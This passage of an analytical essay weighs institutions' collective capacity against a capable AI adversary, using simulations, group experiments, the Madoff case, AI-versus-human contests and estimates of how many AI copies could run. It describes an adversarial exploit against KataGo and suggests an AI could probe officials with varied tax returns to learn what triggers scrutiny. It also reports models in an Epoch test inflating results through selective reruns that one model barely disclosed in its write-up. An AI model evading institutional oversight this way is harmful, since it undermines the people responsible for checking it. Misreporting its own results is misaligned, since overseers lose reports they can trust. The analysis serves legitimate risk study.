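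*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports a repeat of the simulation on 1,000 random landscapes with teams of nine. The random teams reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the nine best individuals, and did better in 97.6% of the runs. The best individuals did worse because they were so alike. On one landscape, all nine used the step lengths 4 and 12, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

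A small example, adapted from *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023), shows how people can combine knowledge that no one of them holds. A problem has four possible solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Ann can improve a to b and c to d, but gets stuck at b. Bob can only improve b to c. Averaged over the four starting points, Ann scores 0.75 and Bob 0.69. Yet starting from a, two copies of Ann stop at b, while Ann and Bob together move to b, then c, then d.

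The theorem generalises this, under the following assumptions:

- All solvers rank the solutions in the same way, with one best solution and no ties.
- A solver never makes a solution worse, and gains nothing by trying twice.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point, and one solver has the highest average score.
- At every point short of the best solution, someone in the pool can make an improvement.
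- Solvers work in relay, and the pool contains unlimited copies of each of them.

It follows that at some large enough team size, a randomly drawn team will outperform an equally large team of the top scorers from a much bigger random draw.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that this conclusion does little more than restate its assumptions. She imagined a pool of six solvers and a die with one face for each. Fifty throws have a better than 99.9% chance of producing a team that includes all six. Ten thousand throws produce well over fifty copies of the best solver, so the "best fifty" are all the same solver. The assumptions guarantee that all six together always succeed and that one alone sometimes fails. An employer can't clone applicants, and real people with the same skills would divide up the work. Ten copies of one algorithm told to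 paint a house would all paint the same wall.

Thompson also found that Hong and Page's theorem is false as stated because they had not excluded ties. Finally, she challenged their simulation by building teams that were as diverse as possible by their own measure. These teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams, so she attributed the random teams' performance to randomness, which often improves algorithms, rather than to diversity.

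The missing condition was easy to add, and Page added it in his 2015 reply. Grim and colleagues also answer the point about randomness well. Hong and Page's measure compares step lengths position by position, so it rates the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, though they contain the same steps. When Grim and colleagues built teams to cover as many different step lengths as possible, these teams clearly beat the random ones because they had more methods to try.

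The same study nevertheless undercuts the broad lesson people drew from the simulation. On a random landscape, success on one problem does not predict success on the next, so the "best" solvers are merely lucky. Grim and colleagues smoothed the landscapes so that neighbouring points had similar heights. Skill then carried over from one problem to another, as we expect of experts. Beyond a modest degree of smoothing, teams of top performers beat random teams, though narrowly (0.760 against 0.756 in one setting). Random teams regained the lead when the solvers had more step lengths to choose from.

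Romaniega sides with Thompson against these replies, and shows that ability beats diversity when more realistic assumptions replace the clones. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, think that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that models of this kind can't reliably establish when. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier experiments, which suggest that diversity matters more for estimates and ability more for hard technical problems.

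Thompson seems right about the theorem, which gives an agency no reason to choose its staff at random. The simulation usefully illustrates that a second analyst with the same methods adds little once the first is stuck. The case for complementary skills in firms has a different basis, and Imas and colleagues' model quantifies it. The assumption about clones fits copies of an AI better than it fits people, though even copies would behave like Thompson's fifty identical solvers only if they all got stuck in the same places.

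### Information that never enters the discussion

In Hong and Page's relay, anyone who can improve the solution does so. Real groups often fail to do this. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this failure in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They had groups of four students choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points against four for each of the others.

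When every student received all the information, 67% of them preferred A before the discussion, and 83% of the groups chose A. In other groups, Stasser and Titus divided up the same information. Each student learned all of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, and the four students had different pairs, so together they still knew everything. This is called a hidden profile, because the right choice appears only when people combine their information. Discussion did not help these groups find A. When most students started out preferring the same wrong candidate, 24% of the groups chose A, about the same as the share of individuals who had favoured A beforehand. When the students started out divided between the other two candidates, 12% did.

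Shared facts come up in group discussion more often than unshared ones, partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. In a group of four, a fact that only one member knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴). In a group of eight, the chance rises to 94% for a fact everyone knows but stays at 30% for a fact only one person knows. Adding people therefore tilts the discussion further toward shared facts, unless they bring information of their own and are asked for it.

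*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined the results of 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile, where the information needed for the right answer was split among the members, were eight times less likely to find that answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups with a hidden profile talked far more about what everybody already knew than about what only one member knew. The groups that brought out more of the unshared information made better decisions, and it made no difference whether they met in person or communicated by computer.

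These are hard tests, because the experimenters arranged the facts so that first impressions would be wrong. If each member's partial information had pointed to the right candidate, failing to share the rest would have done no harm. Most of the participants were also strangers with no assigned roles, while an agency has files that its staff can read and specialists whom they know to ask. Still, a careful adversary would try to create a case that looks harmless to each official and alarming only when someone assembles the pieces.

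### The Madoff fraud

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying investors with money from newer investors while claiming to trade shares and options. It collapsed in December 2008, when customers asked for more money than he had. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had many chances to stop him before then. According to its Inspector General's report, *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), the SEC had received six substantive complaints about his business since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. None of these inquiries established whether the trades had taken place.

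Harry Markopolos, an options specialist at a Boston investment firm, had worked out by 2000 that Madoff was running a fraud. His employer wanted a product to compete with Madoff's, so he tried to reproduce Madoff's returns but couldn't. He later told Congress that he had suspected fraud within five minutes and needed less than four hours of calculation to prove it. He complained to the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The 2005 complaint, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund Is a Fraud*, listed about thirty warning signs, including that Madoff's strategy would have required more index options than existed.

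The Inspector General's account describes failures at almost every point where an agency is supposed to combine its knowledge. The Boston office didn't pass on the 2000 complaint, and the New York office dismissed the 2001 version after a day. One team of examiners looked only for front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders) because that was what they knew about. They drafted a letter asking another regulator for independent trading data but never sent it because they decided the data would take too long to review. Examiners from Washington and New York investigated the same matter without knowing of each other until Madoff told one team that the other already had the documents.

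In 2006 Madoff gave investigators the number of his account at the clearing house that holds US shares. Nobody checked the account with the clearing house. If they had, they would have found holdings in the tens of millions of dollars, not the billions shown on his customers' statements. In Garicano's terms, staff who couldn't solve the case thought they had solved it, so they didn't pass it to anyone who could.

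The comparison with Markopolos is somewhat unfair to the SEC. He had three helpers, he was an expert in the instruments that Madoff claimed to use, and he didn't have thousands of other firms to supervise. The SEC also receives many complaints that come to nothing. But the decisive check wasn't difficult, which weakens this excuse. A market couldn't make up for the agency's failure, as one arguably did for Challenger, because Madoff's fund had no traded shares. Professionals who distrusted the fund could only keep their money out, which didn't lower any public price.

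The SEC had the legal power to demand Madoff's records, staff who understood options, and a correct analysis that someone had sent it. These gave it the potential capacity to catch him, but its realised capacity, meaning what it managed to do with them, was lower than that of four people working in their spare time. Staff numbers and budgets mostly measure potential capacity, whereas an adversary has to beat only realised capacity. Madoff did so for at least sixteen years without any unusual intelligence. An agency can narrow the gap between the two without spending much. After the fraud, SEC examiners began routinely contacting custodians and customers to confirm that assets existed.

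## Tasks that cannot be divided, and contests between a group and one stronger player

An agency can share work among specialists only if the work can be divided. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this severely limits what organisations can do. He argues in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that a company is superhuman only at tasks that many people can work on in parallel. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But a company the size of Microsoft that needed to win at Go in 2010 could have appointed its strongest player and still probably would not have played much better than that person, so it would have lost to the world champion.

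Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. Prediction markets can pool people's forecasts, but he knows of no comparable way to pool their strategic judgement, and he thinks companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. An institution needs good strategy against a capable adversary, and if he is right, a large staff improves its strategy less than step 1 of the argument suggests.

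Most work lies somewhere between airliners and Go. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows how much even a small indivisible part limits the benefit of adding people. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and n workers can split the rest perfectly, they finish faster than one worker by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a tenth of a task must be done in sequence, ten workers finish about five times as fast as one and a hundred about nine times as fast, but no number of workers can finish ten times as fast. A single worker who thinks ten times as fast can, because speed also shortens the sequential part.

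### Choosing the best of many ideas

Robert Miles has described the ways a group can outperform its members. Specialists make it competent at more things, though no better at each thing than its specialist in that area. A group can also finish a large divisible job sooner than an individual, but it can't react faster than the people involved. Thinking of a strategy can't be divided, but everybody can suggest one and the group can keep the best.

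Miles simulated this and found steeply diminishing returns. Suppose the quality of each person's idea is drawn at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten ideas then averages about 115, the best of a hundred about 125 and the best of a thousand about 132. The expected quality of the best of n ideas is at most 100 + 10√(2 ln n), which grows very slowly. Someone whose ordinary ideas rate 150 would match the best idea from a group of about two million people.

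The model overstates the group's ability because it assumes that people's ideas are unrelated, although colleagues tend to think of similar things, and that the group recognises the best idea when it hears it. Miles's counterexample to the second assumption comes from the 2016 match between AlphaGo, a Go program built by DeepMind, and the champion Lee Sedol. The program played a move that expert commentators first took for a mistake, and went on to win the game. A committee of Go players would probably have voted the move down if anybody had suggested it.

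This second problem matters less when ideas are easy to test. A bank with a thousand proposals for detecting fraud can try them all on old cases, but a government that has to answer an ultimatum gets one attempt, so it depends on the judgement of whoever chooses the answer.

### Small groups on a logic puzzle

Psychologists have directly compared groups with their best members. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006) used a code in which ten letters stood for ten numbers. On each trial, the solvers proposed an equation in letters, learned the answer in letters, guessed part of the code and found out whether the guess was right. For example, if the letters stand for the digits 0 to 9 and A + B = CD, C must be 1, because two different digits add up to at most 17.

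Groups of three, four or five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone, and they used more complex equations. Pairs did only as well as two people working alone, according to Scientific American.

This counts against a strict reading of Yudkowsky's claim. Each equation depends on the answers to earlier ones, so a group can't share out the puzzle like the parts of an aircraft. But the group can still divide the work within each trial, since one person can check another's reasoning. Patrick Laughlin, who led the study, gave a similar explanation in ScienceBlog's *Groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems*, saying that people working together were good at adopting correct answers, rejecting errors and processing information.

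However, groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. The benchmark was also modest, since the best of five randomly chosen people is typically only about 1.2 standard deviations above average. A group can beat that person and still lose to somebody exceptional.

Groups did less well in an earlier experiment, *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991), which compared four-person groups with sets of four people working alone to find a hidden rule. The groups matched the second-best individual at finding correct rules and the best individual at rejecting implausible ones. If this result holds more widely, a committee is better suited to reviewing a licence application than to planning a campaign.

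### The world against a chess champion

Yudkowsky and Miles both cite a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and anyone who wanted to vote online. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, gave the "World Team" 24 hours to vote on each move. More than 58,000 people took part over four months. Kasparov won after 62 moves, when 51% of the voters chose to resign.

Few of these people did any analysis. In *The Kasparov-World Match*, Marko and Haworth (1999) estimate that 90% to 95% of voters saw only the recommendations of four official coaches, who were between 14 and 19 years old. The serious work happened on a bulletin board, where a core of 10 to 20 regulars compared variations using chess programs. One of the coaches, 15-year-old Irina Krush, joined these discussions and presented the results to the voters. According to Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World*, the team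 played the move she recommended every time from move 10 to move 50. The crowd had in effect become an organisation, with analysts, a coordinator and a large membership that mostly followed her advice.

Later analysis suggests that the World Team could still have drawn at move 54, when it chose a losing pawn move. By then its organisation was breaking down. At move 52 the voters narrowly rejected the move agreed on the bulletin board. At move 58 a late email kept Krush's recommendation off the site, and the voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly. One member also showed how weak the voting system was by single-handedly casting 5% of the votes in one round for a move that gave away the queen.

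Marko and Haworth blame most of the team's trouble on poor planning and communication. Marko was not neutral, since he was the bulletin board's volunteer editor, but the endgame analysis doesn't depend on his loyalties. The game therefore supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to. Chess analysis divides fairly well because different people can explore different lines, and the team did this well enough to reach a drawable position against the world's best player. It lost partly because it coordinated badly, whereas Kasparov, who also had a chess program, didn't have to persuade anyone to play his moves.

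In 2025 a larger crowd held Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, to a draw. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the game lasted 32 moves over six weeks and received 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 per move. It began from a random position, so memorised openings were of little use. On move five, 35% of voters chose a move that would have lost a piece for nothing, and it fell only 700 votes short of being played. Chess programs that run on a phone can beat any human, so the draw is evidence of the crowd's own ability only if few of its members consulted one.

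Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, mentions similar games. Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 opponents in 2024, and Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014 but drew with another in 2002, when he was 11. In these five games the crowd drew twice and never won.

Chess also leaves out one of an institution's main advantages, the ability to take several actions at once. A tax authority can open several investigations at the same time, but a large group playing chess makes one move at a time and can use its numbers only to choose that move.

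### Teams of professionals against game programs

The best-known contests between human teams and AI took place in 2017. Although the contests are old and the programs could do nothing but play their games, the contests are still useful because the human players were top professionals.

In May of that year, five Chinese Go professionals, all of them world champions at some point, played one game as a team against AlphaGo in Wuzhen. They discussed every move and still lost. The same week, AlphaGo won all three of its games against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. Because Ke and the team both lost, the results don't show whether five professionals together play better than the best one alone. They suggest only that any gain from consultation was too small to close the gap between the program and the strongest humans. The team's loss fits Yudkowsky's prediction, though one game is little evidence.

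The poker match in January gave the human team more opportunity to use its numbers. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals over 20 days. The professionals played separately, but in the evenings they compared notes on the program's weaknesses and planned how to exploit them the next day. People can divide the search for weaknesses, since each can test a different kind of bet.

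Libratus won by about 1.77 million chips, or 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). One reason was that it also improved overnight, when a supercomputer repaired the most serious gaps the professionals had found in its strategy. The professionals tried to learn faster than Libratus could adapt, and they failed. An agency that needs a year to change a rule would be at a greater disadvantage.

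### The amateur who beat a superhuman Go program

In early 2023, six years after AlphaGo beat the team of five, an amateur named Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a leading Go program that, like AlphaGo, was far stronger than any human professional. He had no computer help while he played.

The help came beforehand from researchers at the AI safety group FAR AI, with whom Pelrine worked. They had trained a second program to look for positions that KataGo misjudged. It played more than a million games against KataGo and found a reliable trick, which is to slowly surround a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones while playing elsewhere as a distraction. A human player would easily spot the danger, but KataGo does not respond until it is too late. The attacking program was otherwise so poor at Go that amateurs could beat it.

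The defeat of the Go program KataGo is the best evidence from games that a weaker side can beat a much stronger one without matching its ability. The search for a winning method suits an institution, because a million test games can be divided among many machines and one person can then learn the method. Copies of KataGo share the same weaknesses, so a method that beats one will beat the rest.

The researchers had two advantages that an institution might lack. They could run KataGo as often as they liked, and it didn't change while they studied it. A regulator might have such access to a model that a developer submits for testing, but not to one that its operator is hiding. Repairs are possible but difficult. KataGo's developers later trained it on positions of this kind, but researchers then trained new attackers that beat the improved versions. Repeated testing would also work for the adversary.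 An AI could submit thousands of slightly different tax returns and learn which features cause an official to look more closely.

### Long-open problems as contests with a whole field

When one AI system solves a problem that a research field has failed to solve for decades, it outperforms many people who worked on the problem for much longer than any game lasts. This has happened several times in 2026, and one of the best documented cases concerns two basic problems in computer science. The first, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The second is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. For decades, the best methods took time roughly proportional to n² and n³ respectively, where n is the length of the list or the number of points. Researchers came to assume that nobody could lower these exponents, and they used the assumption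 to argue that many other problems were hard too.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Claude, a model made by Anthropic, discovered the central algorithm. The result matters because it disproves what the field believed, but the practical gain is negligible. For a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would save less than 2% of the time, and enormous constant factors outweigh even that saving.

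Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Before Claude's algorithm, people could compute those entries one by one, or compute the whole product with a fast recursive method and discard most of it. Claude's algorithm follows a recursive method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 but skips every branch that leads only to unwanted entries. This saves enough time because the algebraic identity behind the method lets many entries share the same branches. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success.

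An Anthropic employee had told an internal Claude research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. The model instead produced the algorithm, in a session of 16 million output tokens (very roughly 12 million words) with no human input. The two authors later simplified and extended the work, and an Anthropic model verified the main results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

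So a large field does not reliably outperform one AI system, even with decades to work on a question it considers central. But three things make this weaker evidence against collective intelligence than it first appears.

Most of the steps came from earlier work in the field. Researchers had spent years proving that if one problem is hard, another must be hard too. Such a proof also means that a fast method for the second problem gives a fast method for the first, so one matrix algorithm led to faster methods for dozens of other problems at once. An opponent who can read everything an institution has published can use that knowledge too.

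The field had probably also put less effort into this approach than the number of researchers in it suggests. Alman and Vassilevska Williams recall that many researchers had come to regard the underlying graph problem as one of the most reliably hard in the subject. When everyone shares such a belief, few people try to disprove it. Correlated errors can therefore reduce a group's capacity when its members all neglect the same idea, as well as when they all give the same wrong answer.

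People learned from the result quickly. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to find a faster method for the corresponding problem with four or more numbers. By 17 November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues had found a different fast method for 3SUM and extended it to every odd quantity of numbers, as they report in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (2026).

Others made progress by giving the next problem to an AI. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) refutes another of the field's hypotheses, about finding fully connected groups of points in generalised networks. ChatGPT was given an algebraic approach to try on 12 October and obtained the main result "with a little encouragement". *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refutes the same hypothesis and describes the result as "almost entirely due to AI". In both cases people mainly chose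 the problem and took responsibility for the answer, and in the first they also suggested the approach.

People have also used AI to resolve famous problems in other areas of mathematics. In July, Levent Alpöge of Harvard and Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). In September, OpenAI used an unreleased model to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, although Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, notes a dispute with a mathematician who had been working on related problems.

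Mathematics suits such contests because a correct answer is usually much easier to check than to find. The Jacobian counterexample is a list of polynomials that any mathematician can verify by hand, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. A system can therefore fail any number of times in private and still win with one success. Developers have little reason to publicise the problems their models failed to solve, so we can't infer from these victories how often an attempt succeeds. An adversary trying to deceive an agency may not get a second attempt, but one looking for a flaw in its software can try again.

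### Old ciphers

The decoding of a historical cipher is a smaller example that bears on the division of knowledge. In the autumn of 2026 Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity firm, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a blurry scan of a coded letter that nobody had fully read since one of Napoleon's generals received it in 1809. The model deciphered it in about six hours. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) points out that the model both transcribed the marks and broke the code, which are normally jobs for different specialists.

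A model that has both skills avoids the meetings, referrals and lost information that come with dividing such work. But codes from 1809 are very weak by modern standards, and the letter probably went unread for so long mainly because few qualified people had spent time on it. It is therefore poor evidence about a contest with an agency that is paying attention. It is more relevant to backlogs, since every large institution has problems that its staff could solve but never get round to. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes AI doing similar work on other archives, including 10 million Hebrew pages.

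### An invention that two models could not match

AI did much worse in a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models tried to invent a better way of training language models. Their work was judged against a human-written paper, which neither had seen, on a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours on a GPU, the kind of chip used to train AI, and no internet access.

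GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or a generous 35% if we ignore how much it slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from methods it already knew. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

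Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the human method. These models didn't need to come up with the idea, so carrying it out must also have been difficult.

One likely reason AI failed at this in the same month that it refuted two central hypotheses is that training methods are harder to check than proofs. A step in a proof is right or wrong, and a model can often find out which by reasoning. Judging a training method requires long experiments with noisy results, in which a lucky run can look like progress.

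The comparison was also harder for the models than it looks. Thousands of researchers try out training methods every year, and the test used one that had worked well enough to publish, so each model was competing alone against a method selected from a whole field's work. By Miles's reasoning about the best of many ideas, a system as good as a typical researcher could still lose such a contest nearly every time. Compared with the games, the test is therefore better evidence that a large community can outperform a single capable system, at least while the system gets only a few attempts.

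Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research tasks and measured how well they designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI wrote the models' code so that programming skill would not affect their scores. The best expert attempt at each task used an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and the model's average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. As in Laughlin's experiments, the human standard was the best single attempt at each task. A laboratory whose members criticised one another's plans might have set a higher standard.

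## How many copies an AI could run, and how fast

An agency grows by hiring and training people, which takes years, while the operator of an AI model can start another copy in moments if hardware is available. Steps 3 and 4 of the argument therefore depend on how much hardware there is, how much of it each copy needs, and what it costs.

### What limits the number of copies

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write one token, the chips do roughly two arithmetic operations for each weight the model uses. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, because the chips must also work out how to adjust the weights. The computation used to train a model could therefore generate about three times as much text as the model was trained on.

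Developers train models on so much text that the same computing could run the equivalent of a very large workforce. If a developer trained a model on 20 trillion tokens, that computing could generate 60 trillion. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 60 trillion tokens equal 250 million working days, or about 1.1 million years of work at 225 days a year.

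The real figure is lower because chips spend much of their time moving data when they generate text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works this out for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights once takes 0.87 milliseconds. Every copy on the rack shares that reading, so running only one copy is wasteful.

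Each copy also needs its own memory for the text it is working on, about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, adding copies makes better use of the rack until there are about 870. After that, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and each new copy slows the others. If every copy is working on 25,000 tokens, the limit is about 130 copies.

Copies that have to keep a long case in context therefore need much more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million Nvidia chips of this generation that existed at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million a second for requests of 128,000. If each copy writes 35 tokens a second, the chips could run about 570 million copies with the shorter requests and 14 million with the longer ones.

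### Estimates since 2022

Holden Karnofsky made a well-known early estimate in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that the first AI able to do a remote worker's job would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. At that rate, 10³⁰ operations would run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky put this at 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

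He took the framework from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing such an AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. He chose assumptions that fitted such an AI arriving early, around 2036, and said Cotra's central estimates would give even more copies.

One objection is that newer models reason at length before they answer, so each task can cost far more than Karnofsky's ratio suggests. OpenAI's o3 model cost around $3,000 per task at its most expensive setting in late 2024. If the first human-level systems were that expensive, nobody could afford hundreds of millions of copies. But according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a $3,000 task would cost about $18 after two years.

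Later estimates start from actual hardware and models. In October 2025 Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI had enough computing power to run about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks its models could already do, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. Much of this uncertainty is about how many tokens a model needs to do a person's work. If GPT-5 needed as many tokens as a person for the same work, OpenAI had about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which gives between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the brain's gives only about 100,000.

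Li and Bye (2026) give the newest estimate, which covers the whole world, in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They start from the expected supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, and conclude that the chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of copies of today's most capable models at once. Epoch AI gives the range as 33 to 171 million. Because the copies need no nights or weekends off, they could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model.

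No single operator has all these chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. A company with a tenth of the total could run between 3 and 17 million copies of a leading model, but only if it stopped training new models and serving customers. With 1% of its computing, it could still run at least 30,000 copies, which is more than the number of staff at most agencies.

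### How quickly the number grows

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together these factors give 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten years of such growth would allow ten billion copies for every one that can run today.

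Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for very long. Even without that growth, they expect the cost of running a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

Recent measurements fit the hardware part of this estimate. Its first two factors multiply to 3.75, and Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run a fixed model grows about 3.4-fold a year. Li reports faster growth for the kind of work agents do in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, although raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Capacity grew faster than raw computing power because newer chips also have better memory and communicate better with one another, which long tasks depend on.

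The number of copies of the best model may grow more slowly than this, because a developer can use additional computing power to make each copy better, by running a larger model or letting each copy think for longer, instead of running more copies. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that customer demand for tokens is growing about tenfold each year, so anyone who diverts millions of copies to another purpose gives up a lot of revenue.

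### How fast one copy can work

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a future model that could run as millions of copies on the hardware used to train it, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power.

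These multiples depend on how fast a human is taken to think. AI 2027 equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which implies that a human thinks ten words a second. Epoch AI's figure is 6.3, which would make the same copy about 79 times as fast as a human.

Today's hardware can reach the lower part of Amodei's range if we count only the rate of thinking. After Epoch AI's corrections for real-world inefficiency, the rack running Kimi K2.6 needs about 8 milliseconds for each step, or about 125 tokens a second per copy. If a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them, the rate roughly triples to 375. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about 8 tokens a second, so the copy would be 15 to 45 times as fast.

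But models often use more tokens than people do. At 375 tokens a second, a model that needed as many tokens as GPT-5 did would finish a software task that takes a person an hour in 4 to 44 minutes, plus any time it spent waiting for programs to run. By this measure, it works about 1.4 to 13 times as fast as a person. Ten times human speed is therefore a reasonable assumption for a near-future contest, though optimistic for many present tasks.

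### An agency against ten thousand copies

A hypothetical agency has 5,000 people, each of whom works 1,800 hours a year. Its adversary is an AI with 10,000 copies that each run all 8,760 hours of the year at ten times human speed. The assumption is that the work a copy does in six minutes is as good as the work an official does in an hour.

| | Agency | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 5,000 people | 10,000 copies |
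| Hours a year each | 1,800 | 8,760 |
| Speed | 1 | 10 |
| Total human-speed hours | 9 million | 876 million |

The AI supplies about 97 times as many hours of work. Having more workers accounts for only a factor of two, while working around the clock accounts for a factor of nearly five and speed for a factor of ten.

Simple totals overstate the output of large groups, because both people and copies lose output when they have to work together. Suppose instead that output on each side grows only with the square root of the number of workers. Doubling the workforce then raises output by 41%, and the ratio falls from 97 to about 69. Without the speed advantage, it falls to about 7. The square root is only an illustration, and copies may lose more or less to coordination than people do.

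The assumption of equal quality matters most. If a copy's hour is worth a tenth of an official's, the ratio of 97 falls to about 10, and the two sides are level only when a copy's hour is worth about 1% of an official's. This large margin applies only to work that can be done by putting in more hours. If none of the copies can recognise a forged document or think of a new legal argument, giving them more hours may not help.

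The comparison also favors the agency by assuming that all 5,000 of its people work on this one adversary. If only 50 do, they supply 90,000 hours a year, and the AI has nearly 10,000 times as many.

Cost is an obstacle for the adversary for now. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 costs $1 to $10 for a task that takes a software engineer an hour, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. At those prices, the AI's 876 million hours of work would cost between $0.9 billion and $8.8 billion a year, and the agency's 9 million hours would cost between $450 million and $900 million. A criminal gang could not afford the AI's work, though a state could. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, the same work would cost $70 million to $700 million after one year. The agency could then buy it too, so the outcome would partly depend on who controls the hardware.

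### When speed has to wait

A fast worker still has to wait for slow things, such as a judge's ruling. Amdahl's law limits the gain from speed in the same way it limits the gain from adding workers. In its formula, s is now the share of the original time that must pass at the outside world's pace, and n is how many times as fast the AI does the rest.

Suppose 20% of a ten-day task is waiting. An AI working at ten times human speed would cut the eight days of work to 0.8 days, but the two days of waiting would remain. The task would take 2.8 days, about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even an infinitely fast AI would need two days, so the task could be sped up at most five times.

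| Share spent waiting | Work done 10 times as fast | Work done 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

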